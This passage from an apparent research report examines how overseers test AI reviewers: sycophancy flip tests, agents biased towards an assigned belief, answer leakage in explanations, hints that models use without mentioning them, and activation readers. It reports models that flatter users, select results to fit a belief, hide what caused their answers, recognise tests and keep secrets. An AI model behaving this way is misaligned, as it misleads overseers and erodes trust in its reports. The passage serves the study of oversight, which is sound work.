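Moving towards the user's opinion increased GPT-4o-mini's error by about 10 percentage points where the model had already updated too far, and reduced it by about the same amount where it hadn't updated far enough. The increase was inevitable, since raising an estimate that is already too high takes it further from the target. The reduction is more informative, because it means that the user's opinion didn't usually push the model far past the target. Atwell and colleagues don't regard this as good reasoning, since the model reaches a better answer for the wrong reason.

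BASIL doesn't require known correct answers, so it can be used on questions that nobody can settle. But its Bayesian target includes only the evidence E and gives no weight to anyone's opinion, so a model that sensibly takes account of an informed opinion can be marked as making an error. The third-party control has a related weakness. An engineer who has maintained a service for years probably knows more about it than a stranger with a randomly chosen name, so a model may be right to give her opinion more weight.

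### Statements and questions

How an overseer phrases her belief also affects the answer. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine with statements of the same content. The researchers wrote the statements as plain assertions, beliefs ("I believe…") and convictions ("I am convinced…"), some in the first person and some about "the user". Two AI judges scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

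Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the judges' scale. That figure is a difference in ratings, not the share of answers that flipped. Among statements, convictions scored highest and plain assertions lowest, and first-person statements scored higher than those about "the user". The size of the gap may not carry over to debugging, because the scores depended considerably on the choice of judge and the topics had no clearly correct answers.

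The study also found that having a model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy much more than instructing it not to be sycophantic. The engineer could do this herself by asking "Is the cache at fault?" instead of stating her suspicion. That hides how committed she is, but it still reveals which component she has in mind. "What is at fault?" would reveal less, so it is a better neutral version for a flip test.

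### Same data, opposite hypotheses

A research report can follow the overseer's belief through the choice of data or statistical method, which is harder to see than a change in a one-word answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) looked for this by giving AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, studied four disputed questions: how immigration changes public support for welfare, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria influences body weight.

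Each agent received a short description of the scientist it was to play, such as one who favours tougher or looser immigration laws. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred as its main finding. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question, 160 in all.

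On all four questions, the two groups reported systematically different findings. In the immigration study, agents that favoured immigration tended to report that it raises support for welfare, and those that opposed it tended to report that it lowers support. The average gap between the two groups was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years. This broke any real link with welfare attitudes, so the smaller gap that remained must have come from the agents' choices.

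According to the logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. When immigration appeared to lower support for welfare in early models, one anti-immigration agent reported the pattern as a consistent finding. A pro-immigration agent with essentially the same numbers attributed them to differences between countries and planned further adjustments. The groups' results moved apart over the ten rounds, and the agents then widened the gap by choosing main findings that suited their beliefs.

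Reading the final reports would not have exposed this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of 40 sampled reports. The reviewers were probably right about most of the individual analyses. Each was one of many defensible choices, and the belief influenced which one the agent reported.

Other studies found that a belief alone had much less effect. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same immigration question to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running GPT 5.5. They compared a neutral prompt with one describing a scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimates hardly changed. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex.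 These changes are small enough to be due to chance.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) likewise found only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and agents told that it was implausible. The experiment covered nearly 5,000 runs with four models and three datasets.

Differences in design might explain the disagreement. Miao and colleagues prompted agents to approach the analysis from their assigned perspective and reminded them of it before every round. Their agents also had to select a single finding, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run. Averaging would hide selective reporting in the numbers, though not in the verdicts. In both studies, the agent played a character who held the belief. An agent serving a user with the same belief might behave differently.

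Explicit requests for support had much larger effects. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed much the same. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%. Claude Code mostly reached these verdicts by leaving out a rule for what would count as support. Of the 12 runs whose plans contained no such rule, at least 10 supported the hypothesis. An overseer would need to compare both the estimates and the verdicts to see that the verdicts had changed while the estimates had stayed stable.

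In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the sceptical framing and a prompt that openly encouraged searching for a favourable result. However, an AI auditor that could see the full working rejected 57% of the runs under the encouraging prompt, compared with 21% under the sceptical framing. Openly pressing for a result seems to leave more visible errors in the working than stating a belief does.

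An answer doesn't always shift the way the overseer wants. Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results and asked for a neutral reading, an honest one, a brutally critical one or the strongest possible positive case. They scored changes in the factual conclusion separately from changes in tone. When the data contained a clear effect, the critical request produced a wrong conclusion in 97% of replies, compared with none for the neutral request. When the study was too small to settle anything, the request for a positive case produced a wrong conclusion every time, but most of those replies stated too confidently that there was no effect rather than inventing one.

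The tone of the replies changed much more readily than their conclusions. The critical request changed the tone in at least 83% of replies for every dataset. This included a dataset whose apparent effect had another explanation, for which the conclusion never changed. A tester who counted a gloomier tone as a flip would therefore greatly overstate how often the substance had changed.

Miao and colleagues propose a way to use such experiments to judge a single report. They collect thousands of acceptable analyses from agents with opposing and neutral beliefs, then calculate the fraction whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one, which they call the m-value. A low m-value suggests that someone may have selected the analysis for its result. Collecting the analyses for the immigration question cost about $100. Of the human teams' analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of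 that collection. However, an unusual analysis can still be the best one, and the m-value can't flag an agent whose typical result matches what the overseer expected.

### Where the test breaks

A flip test can show that an answer changed, but not whether it should have. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that an answer is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief or preference, the model has moved towards it, and the shift has compromised accuracy, independent reasoning or a needed correction. To judge the last condition, they suggest asking whether a knowledgeable and honest adviser would have said something materially different. The standard is sensible, but an overseer who could apply it reliably would often not need the model's advice. Researchers can apply it because they choose questions whose answers they already know.

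The test also misses the influence of any belief the tester doesn't think to vary. The engineer may remove her suspicion from the request but leave a comment in the code that reads "cache bug again?". Small changes in wording can matter too. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results, but searched for them when the request presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. A tester who had tried only the direct request would have passed both agents.

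Asking the model what it assumes about the user can help find hidden cues. When Cheng and colleagues did this with trivia questions, "seeking confirmation" was among the most common phrases in the replies. The engineer could ask the same about her request and then vary the assumptions the model lists. The list might be incomplete or wrong, but it could point her to a cue she had overlooked.

A model can echo the overseer without giving an answer that would change when the overseer's stated view does. It can accept a mistaken premise and build on it, or leave out a correction, which Li and colleagues count as sycophancy. The chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number game misled people through the examples it chose. To detect this, a tester has to compare what the responses include and omit, as well as their conclusions.

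Models can also recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned possibly being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

A model can pass this test by being stubborn. A system that blames the cache for every fault has a flip rate of zero, but its diagnoses are uninformative. Shapira and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a model accepts good corrections as well as how often it gives in to unsupported claims. The engineer could include some old faults that the system first diagnosed wrongly, give it a log entry that points to the real cause, and count how often it changes its diagnosis.

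An answer based on a belief that the model and the overseer already share is harder to detect. Many programmers would suspect the cache when a website shows old prices, and a model trained on their writing probably would too. It may blame the cache whether the engineer says nothing, agrees or objects, without using the code. The model then passes the flip test as an independent reviewer, although its review contains only what she already believed. To expose this, she has to keep her stated opinion the same and change the evidence, for example by moving the fault to the database in a copy of the code and checking whether the diagnosis changes to match.

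## Finding the reference answer inside the explanation

Suppose the engineer tests a new AI reviewer on an old fault whose cause she knows, because a colleague traced it to the database months ago. She gives the reviewer the code and the original ticket. It identifies the database as the cause and explains why. But the last comment on the ticket reads "fixed by rebuilding the database index", so the reviewer could have copied its diagnosis from that comment without understanding the code.

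The reference answer is the one the overseer or grader considers correct. Answer leakage occurs when the input or the explanation being tested already states or implies that answer, so a good score proves little.

### How the answer gets in

Sometimes people deliberately put the reference answer in the explanation. Developers often train a model on worked solutions written by a model. When the model writing the solutions can't solve a problem, developers commonly show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this does in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, write solutions to 935 mathematics problems, once without seeing the answers and once after being shown each answer and asked to reach it. They kept only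 solutions that ended correctly and trained a copy of the model on each set. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the copy trained on the unaided solutions scored 95.1% and the other copy 78.9%. On problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%.

All the solutions in both sets ended in the right answer, so checking final answers could not have distinguished the sets. Most of the drop in accuracy came from asking the model to reach the answer it was shown. Accuracy was 90.7% when the prompt still showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, and 93.7% and 94.3% with two more neutral instructions. These figures measure what a model learns from such solutions, so they are only indirect evidence of what a human reader would learn. Still, an engineer who gives a model a diagnosis and asks for the reasons behind it should expect reasons chosen to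 fit that diagnosis.

A hint can also reveal the answer, as can comments from a judge that has seen the reference answer, if they are passed back to the system being graded. Explanations often give away the answer too. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people did so about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time in a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

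### Why a plain gain rewards restatement

The obvious way to score an explanation is to see how much it helps an observer predict the answer:

gain = accuracy(question + explanation) − accuracy(question alone)

An explanation that reads "the answer is B" makes the observer right every time, so it gets the largest gain possible.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *RORA* how badly this can distort a comparison. They measured how much explanations raised the average log-probability that a trained evaluator assigned to the right answer on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts were that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. Facts like these raised the log-probability by 0.121. The bare sentence "The answer is True", or its opposite where appropriate,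 raised it by 0.673, close to the maximum possible gain of 0.69 nats for an evaluator that starts at even odds.

### Correcting the score

Researchers developed the main corrections between 2020 and 2024. Hase and colleagues proposed the earliest of them, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers, whether or not those answers are right. (A later section uses explanations as predictors of behaviour.) Their observer is T5-Base, a small language model, which guesses each answer from the question alone, from the question and explanation together, and from the explanation alone. If it guesses correctly from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. LAS averages the gain within each group and then takes the midpoint:

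LAS = ½ (average gain of leaking explanations + average gain of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The plain average is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 23 points. The adjusted score is (30 − 5) / 2 = 12.5.

The two groups now carry equal weight, so each non-leaking explanation counts four times as much as a leaking one. This makes the score unstable when few explanations are non-leaking, and undefined when none are. LAS also doesn't penalise leaking. Hase and colleagues say that a leaking explanation isn't necessarily bad, and a bare restatement of the answer still gets its full gain within the leaking group. Models that wrote explanations for an answer they had been given scored higher on LAS than models that explained without one. A high LAS score therefore doesn't rule out reasoning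 that works backwards from the answer.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, instead compare each explanation with a vacuous one that merely joins the question and the answer. For "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluator sees only this sentence, b, and another sees b together with the real explanation, r. For answer y, the score is

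REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

This is the usable information from the earlier section on measurement, with b as the baseline. In Chen and colleagues' tests on commonsense questions, vacuous explanations scored high on LAS and low on REV.

Jiang and colleagues point out that b already contains the answer. If the evaluator is 98% sure after reading b, even a perfect explanation can add only log₂(1/0.98), or about 0.03 bits. The score then depends mostly on how well the evaluator reads b.

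RORA, Jiang and colleagues' own method, tries to make the evaluator ignore the leak. First, a very simple model learns to guess the answer from the explanation alone. It is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways. A second model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, right or wrong, so that they no longer indicate which answer is correct. Finally, an evaluator trains on all the versions at once, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in some versions and not in others. With R for the explanation and R_L for its leaking part, the target is

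score = I_V(R without R_L → Y | X)

where X is the question and Y the answer. In practice, the score is the evaluator's average log-probability for the right answer minus that of a second evaluator that sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on four kinds of StrategyQA explanation. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Explanation | No correction | LAS | REV | RORA |
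|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts plus the stated answer | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Stated answer only | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

A sound measure should give the first two rows similar scores and put both well above the last two. Only RORA does, since LAS ranked the vacuous sentences above the facts and REV ranked the bare answer above the facts. However, the leaks in this test were blatant and followed a pattern, which suits a method that looks for giveaway words. RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters did, but so did the uncorrected score, so the agreement is little evidence of how well the correction works. If the simple model flags a word that the argument needs, RORA discards part of the argument.

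### Cutting the answer out of borrowed reasoning

The same problem recurs in studies that pass one model's reasoning to another. If the second model answers correctly, it may have followed the reasoning or just copied the conclusion.

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini delete every sentence in the reasoning that stated the answer. They tested five models on 100 medical calculations. The five averaged 29% correct without any reasoning and 41% with full reasoning from one of the three stronger models. With the answer sentences deleted, they averaged 37% to 39%, depending on which model had written the reasoning.

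Most of the benefit therefore remained, but nearly all of it went to the two smallest models, since the other three did about as well with no reasoning. The smallest model also lost the most from the deletions, falling from about 39% to about 30%. Pal and colleagues report no check of how thoroughly o4-mini made the deletions. Even a perfect deletion would leave much of a calculation in place, and a reader told to divide 140 by 0.7 needs only arithmetic to recover the answer.

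In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when one model's reasoning becomes useful to a weaker model. They divided each piece of reasoning into ten parts and gave weaker models increasingly long portions of it. The weaker models either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first. For AIME, a string rule found the first place where the correct number stood on its own. For the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, an AI judge found the first complete statement of the correct answer. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions on each of these two benchmarks and agreed with all of them.

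On AIME, the weaker models that had to answer immediately gave 94.5% of their first correct answers at or after the point where the answer appeared, so they were mostly copying. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so the string rule may sometimes have matched an unrelated number and placed that point too early. That would make the first figure too high and the second too low.

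Some of the early successes were probably on problems the weaker models could have solved unaided. But the researchers also examined 494 cases in which a model failed without help and succeeded with a portion that came before the answer. About half of these portions mainly set out an approach, and about half contained intermediate results. In these cases, the reasoning gave the weaker model help it needed without stating the answer.

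In the logic puzzles, checking only for the complete answer can mislead. When models had to answer immediately, 40.1% of first correct answers came before the full solution had appeared in the text, which could be mistaken for evidence of real reasoning. A solution consists of many separate facts, such as who lives in which house, and on average the text already contained 82.8% of them by the time a model first got the puzzle right.

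In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a similar procedure to rank 12 models by how much their partial reasoning helps weaker models. They recalculated the scores using only portions in which a detector had found no correct answer, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.84 on average. That supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how much the reasoning still helped without the answer, because the ranking would be the same if every model's reasoning became half as useful.

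Leakage matters most when a system earns a reward for making another one succeed. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints for a larger one and rewarded it when the larger model solved the problem. The quickest way to earn that reward is to put the answer in the hint. The share of 1,000 hard problems that the larger model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 19.0% to 39.2%.

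An AI judge then compared each hint with the correct answer. It flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. Even if the larger model solved all of those problems only because of leaked answers, that would explain 3 of the 20 percentage points. This argument holds if the judge missed few leaks, but Labiad and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. The same model had also attempted the problems and graded the attempts. When they gave each problem another problem's hints, the share fell to 23.9%. This shows that the hints were specific to their problems, but leaked answers would be specific too.

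### Answers that a model uses without saying so

A model may also take an answer from its prompt without saying so in its explanation, so the leak isn't visible in the text. To test for this, researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models often left out what had determined their answers, with honest disclosure rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. A follow-up study of 12 open-weight models and six kinds of hint found that the models acknowledged hints at different rates in their reasoning and in their final answers.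 It counted acknowledgements by matching keywords, which can miss paraphrases.

The rate also depends on the kind of model and hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more open about hints than models without reasoning training, but every hint in that comparison stated the user's opinion.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) moved the hint from the prompt into the model's own reasoning. One inserted thought was that the model should avoid mentioning Lincoln. The models' explanations almost never mentioned extreme thoughts like this, even when they had plainly changed the answer. The explanations mentioned plausible-sounding thoughts more often, but still not reliably.

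The engineer therefore can't rule out that the reviewer relied on the ticket just because its reasoning doesn't mention the ticket. She would learn more by deleting the comment about the index and running the review again. A later section applies a similar hint test to systems that read a model's internal activations.

### Judges that overrule the reference answer

A judge given the reference answer can also fail in the opposite way, by not using it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 AI judges on four sets of factual questions. They replaced each reference answer with a wrong one and asked the judges to grade two candidates, one matching the original answer and one matching the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should accept the candidate that matches the replacement and reject the other.

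Many judges didn't follow the replacement reference. When it was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, and accuracy did fall most on candidates that matched the replacement. Qwen-2.5-72B fell to 35.1%, so it must also have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference. GPT-5, by contrast, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version.

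The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the drop, which almost disappeared when the researchers chose replacements that agreed with what a judge already believed. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

A judge that overrules a wrong reference answer may help the overseer, but only if its output shows that it has done so. A verdict of "incorrect" could mean that the candidate answer differs from the reference, or that the judge's own answer does. The overseer will misread the grades if she thinks they are based on her reference when they are based on the judge's own answer. A judge that always follows the reference carries a different risk. If the engineer's colleague was wrong about the database, the judge will reward every review that repeats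 the mistake, and the high scores may make her surer of it.

### Where leakage checks break

A string search for "database" would miss a review that blames "the table scan behind the price query". An AI judge handles such paraphrases better, but both *Reasoning that Travels* and *Beyond Repeated Sampling* instructed the judge to ignore partial answers. Under those instructions, a hint that rules out every component except one would pass, even though it leaves the reader nothing to work out.

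Stricter rules create the opposite problem. They flag sound reasoning, which has to point toward its answer before stating it. A review that traces an outdated price to a slow query, and the slow query to a missing index, practically identifies the database before it reaches its conclusion. LAS would count the review as leaking because a reader could guess the answer from it. A checker that deleted all such text would remove the best part of the review.

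The position of the answer doesn't reliably show whether it was leaked either. In Lee, Lee and colleagues' experiment, 47.4% of the solutions written with the answer in view stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning, but so did 26.6% of those written without it. In a collection split evenly between the two kinds, an early answer would raise the probability of a leak only from 50% to 64%.

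Most detectors also need a reference answer to search for. The engineer can supply her own suspicion when she wants to know whether a review repeats it, but she has no reference answer for an open question.

*Reasoning that Travels* suggests a partial substitute: give the same portion of reasoning to several weaker models and see when they start to agree. On AIME, when four models had to answer immediately and gave the same answer at two successive steps, the correct answer had already appeared in the text 91.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% after agreement at a single step. Stable agreement can therefore indicate a leak when no reference answer is available, though the models may also agree on a wrong answer.

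Finding no leak doesn't prove that there is none. If a hand check of 50 decisions finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The engineer can hide the answer in some explanations herself and count how many the detector misses, but this tests only the kinds of leak she thinks to try.

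## Rerunning the task with only what the overseer has

The engineer can find out how well a system would have done without the evidence, instead of searching a review for leaked answers. A shortcut baseline is a simulated competitor that gets only what the overseer already has, and the real output has to score higher. The prompt-only monitor in Anwar and colleagues' framework is one example.

To build a baseline, the overseer lists what she had before she read the review: the ticket, a description of the service and her suspicion about the cache. She gives all this to a capable model but leaves out the code, which is the evidence the review should depend on. She supplied the code herself, but she has never worked through it. She has this model and the real reviewer diagnose the same faults, scores both by the same rule, and credits the reviewer only with the difference between their scores.

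Suppose she does this with 50 old faults. The reviewer gets 36 right and the model without the code gets 30, so the code accounts for 12 percentage points of the reviewer's 72% accuracy. That estimate is uncertain. If both were right about 26 faults, then only the reviewer was right about 10 and only the model without the code was right about 4. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

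The comparison also exposes some leaks. If a comment on the ticket names the cause, both systems can copy it, so both scores rise and the difference between them shrinks. A leak in the code itself would help only the reviewer, so the comparison would miss it.

Researchers have long used such baselines to check tests of language understanding. A question-only baseline answers questions about pictures without seeing them. It often succeeds because answers such as the colour of a banana are easy to guess. A hypothesis-only baseline judges whether a second sentence follows from a first after reading only the second. It can do well if, for example, the test's writers tended to use words like "nobody" in the false sentences. If either baseline scores high, a model can pass the test without the ability it was meant to measure.

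### Tools that put a model's internal numbers into English

The same problem affects tools that describe what is happening inside a language model. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's activations, and an activation reader turns them into English.

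Overseers want tools that describe a model's activations because these may contain information that the model never writes down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Such a suspicion would be privileged information, meaning a fact about the model that someone can read from its internal state but can't infer from its inputs and outputs. But activations also contain information from the prompt, and an overseer who wrote the prompt learns little from a description that restates it.

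Most activation readers use a second language model, often a copy of the one under study. Patchscopes inserts the activation for a single token into the second model while that model processes an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is", which the model then completes. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about activations, and inserts the activations for every token in the text. Activation oracles also answer questions, but are trained on additional tasks, such as predicting the words that came before or after an activation.

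Natural language autoencoders work without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

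FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstructed one and h̄ is the average of all activations. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well and still be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that the score stays the same under any consistent swap of meanings. If the first model wrote "database" wherever it should write "cache", and the second model swapped the words back, the rebuilt activations would be just as accurate, but an engineer reading the descriptions would check the database instead of the cache.

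There are also reasons to expect the descriptions to restate the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin training the autoencoders with another model's summaries of the text, and the finished autoencoders sometimes quote the prompt word for word. They also invent details that aren't in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all the tests they used to track the autoencoders' progress, and they use those tests only to compare autoencoders with one another.

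### The same questions without the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) reports the missing baseline for Patchscopes and LIT. The test used six sets of questions, taken from earlier evaluations of these tools, about facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. The model under study reads a text that names the country, athlete or star, and the tool must answer the question from that model's activations. For the baseline, an ordinary copy of the model received only the text and the question.

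With Llama 3, the baseline and LIT each answered 64% of questions correctly on average, while Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral, another small open-weight model, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Patchscopes came last even though it gave a separate answer for each layer into which the researchers inserted the activation, and they counted a question as correct if any of these answers was right.

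The activation readers never saw the text, so they must have obtained at least the subject's name from the activations. To test whether the readers needed anything more, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama 3 and asked it the same questions. With the activations for every token, this method also averaged 64%. It did worse than LIT on the two sets about athletes and better on the set about which country a food comes from.

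The detour shows that recovering the text would be enough to get LIT's score, though it doesn't prove LIT works that way. Either way, these questions can't show whether a tool reveals anything about the model beyond the text the model has just read.

### Facts that only one of the models knows

A better test uses facts that only the model under study has learned. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained Llama 3 on their biographies. They did not train the activation reader on these biographies.

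In one version, the attributes matched what a person's name suggests, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. LIT's answers matched the unshuffled attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned, so LIT was probably guessing from the names. In a third version, with made-up people and made-up attributes, both tools scored zero on all six attributes, although the researchers had checked that the model had learned the facts.

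They also tried the reverse, training the activation reader, but not the model under study, on the invented facts. A faithful reader could not have found these facts in the model's activations. Yet LIT's answers matched them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes' answers matched 24% to 50% of the time. Some of this could be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the higher figures suggest that the tools were reporting their own knowledge rather than the other model's.

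Activation oracles have done better on a similar test. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the small model Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "moon". In one condition, they had the model write uninformative text, so a competitor who saw only the text would have had few clues. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B still often recovered the word when the secret-keeping model had been trained to offer clues, but it did so less often when the model had been trained to refuse.

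Training an oracle on the secret-keeping model itself made it worse at naming the secret. In the clearest case, averaged over five kinds of prompt, the original oracle named the exact word 94% of the time, while oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the word in these oracles' own activations, so an oracle's failure to mention something isn't good evidence that the model doesn't know it.

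### Telling a true account from a close false one

An overseer reading a description must be able to reject even plausible false accounts of what the model was doing. Denamganaï tested this on 96 chatbot conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of details such as the topic or the user's request. It then turned each account into up to eight fluent but false versions by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright".

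An AI judge received the true account and its rivals in random order and had to pick the true one. Its evidence was either the transcript or an autoencoder's explanation of one activation from near the end of the conversation. The judge's score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

A judge can beat 0.5 without any evidence. All the rivals are edits of one account, so the account that most resembles the others is probably the original. To measure how much the line-up gives away, Denamganaï kept it the same but gave the judge evidence from a different conversation. The resulting score is the shuffled-evidence floor, and the gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right evidence closes:

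gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

In one version of the Qwen results, a paraphrase replaced the true account so that the judge couldn't rely on wording the account shared with its rivals.

| Evidence | True account | Score | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Original wording | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Transcript | Paraphrased | 0.965 | 0.575 | 91.8% |
| Explanation | Original wording | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
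| Explanation | Paraphrased | 0.591 | 0.533 | 12.5% |

The gain with Gemma's explanations was about 25%. An overseer who compared the raw score of 0.615 only with guessing would credit Qwen's explanations with more than twice what they contributed.

The explanations did convey what a conversation was broadly about. The judge scored 0.857 with Qwen's explanations when the false accounts came from other conversations, so what the explanations lost was mostly detail. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better, with a gain of 19%, but Denamganaï gave it only the generic request "Describe this text." rather than the specific questions such oracles are trained to answer.

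The experiment's design causes part of the gap. Denamganaï kept a rival account only if another AI judge, reading the transcript, preferred the true one. This removed most rivals that could have fooled a transcript reader. The explanation also described only one activation, while the transcript contained the whole conversation.

More fundamentally, every question in this test can be answered from the transcript, which the overseer already has. Like the log summary discussed earlier, an explanation might save her time, but it can't add any Shannon information to the transcript. The test therefore measures how much of the conversation the explanation preserves, and even a tool that preserved all of it would give her no new information.

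### Did the hint cause the answer?

Denamganaï's second experiment concerns whether a hint caused a model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. It adapts the hint test that Chen, Benton and colleagues used, but the two models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. In some cases, a hint such as a professor's opinion changed the model's answer, so the hint was the cause. In the others, the model gave the hinted answer even without the hint. The two kinds of prompt look alike, and only the run without a hint, which no judge saw, distinguishes them.

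This design also had a shortcut. Hints that had caused the model's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the other hints pointed to the model's own answer, which was usually right. A judge who knew the subject could score 0.82 on one of the two question sets by blaming the hint whenever it was wrong, without knowing anything about the model. The shuffled-evidence floor doesn't detect this shortcut, because giving the judge another prompt removes the question as well as the hint. Denamganaï therefore also scored the judges on only the cases in which every hint was wrong.

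On these cases, no method that relied on the explanations gained more than 8% for either model. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. A judge that read the prompt gained 17% for Qwen, perhaps by estimating how likely Qwen was to follow the hint, but only 4% for Gemma.

The activations did contain the information. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on activations, separated the two kinds of case. It scored 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model and question set, compared with 0.5 for chance. Information about the right answers may also have helped the probe, but it still scored 0.84 for Qwen on a small set of questions where that information was useless. The autoencoders apparently left out something in their input. Denamganaï read the activations at only one position in each prompt, so an explanation from another position might have mentioned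 the hint.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a study by Karvonen and colleagues of several tools that read activations, including autoencoders. The tools were no better than a baseline given only the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise, though Denamganaï's probe suggests that they hold some.

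### Auditing with and without the explanations

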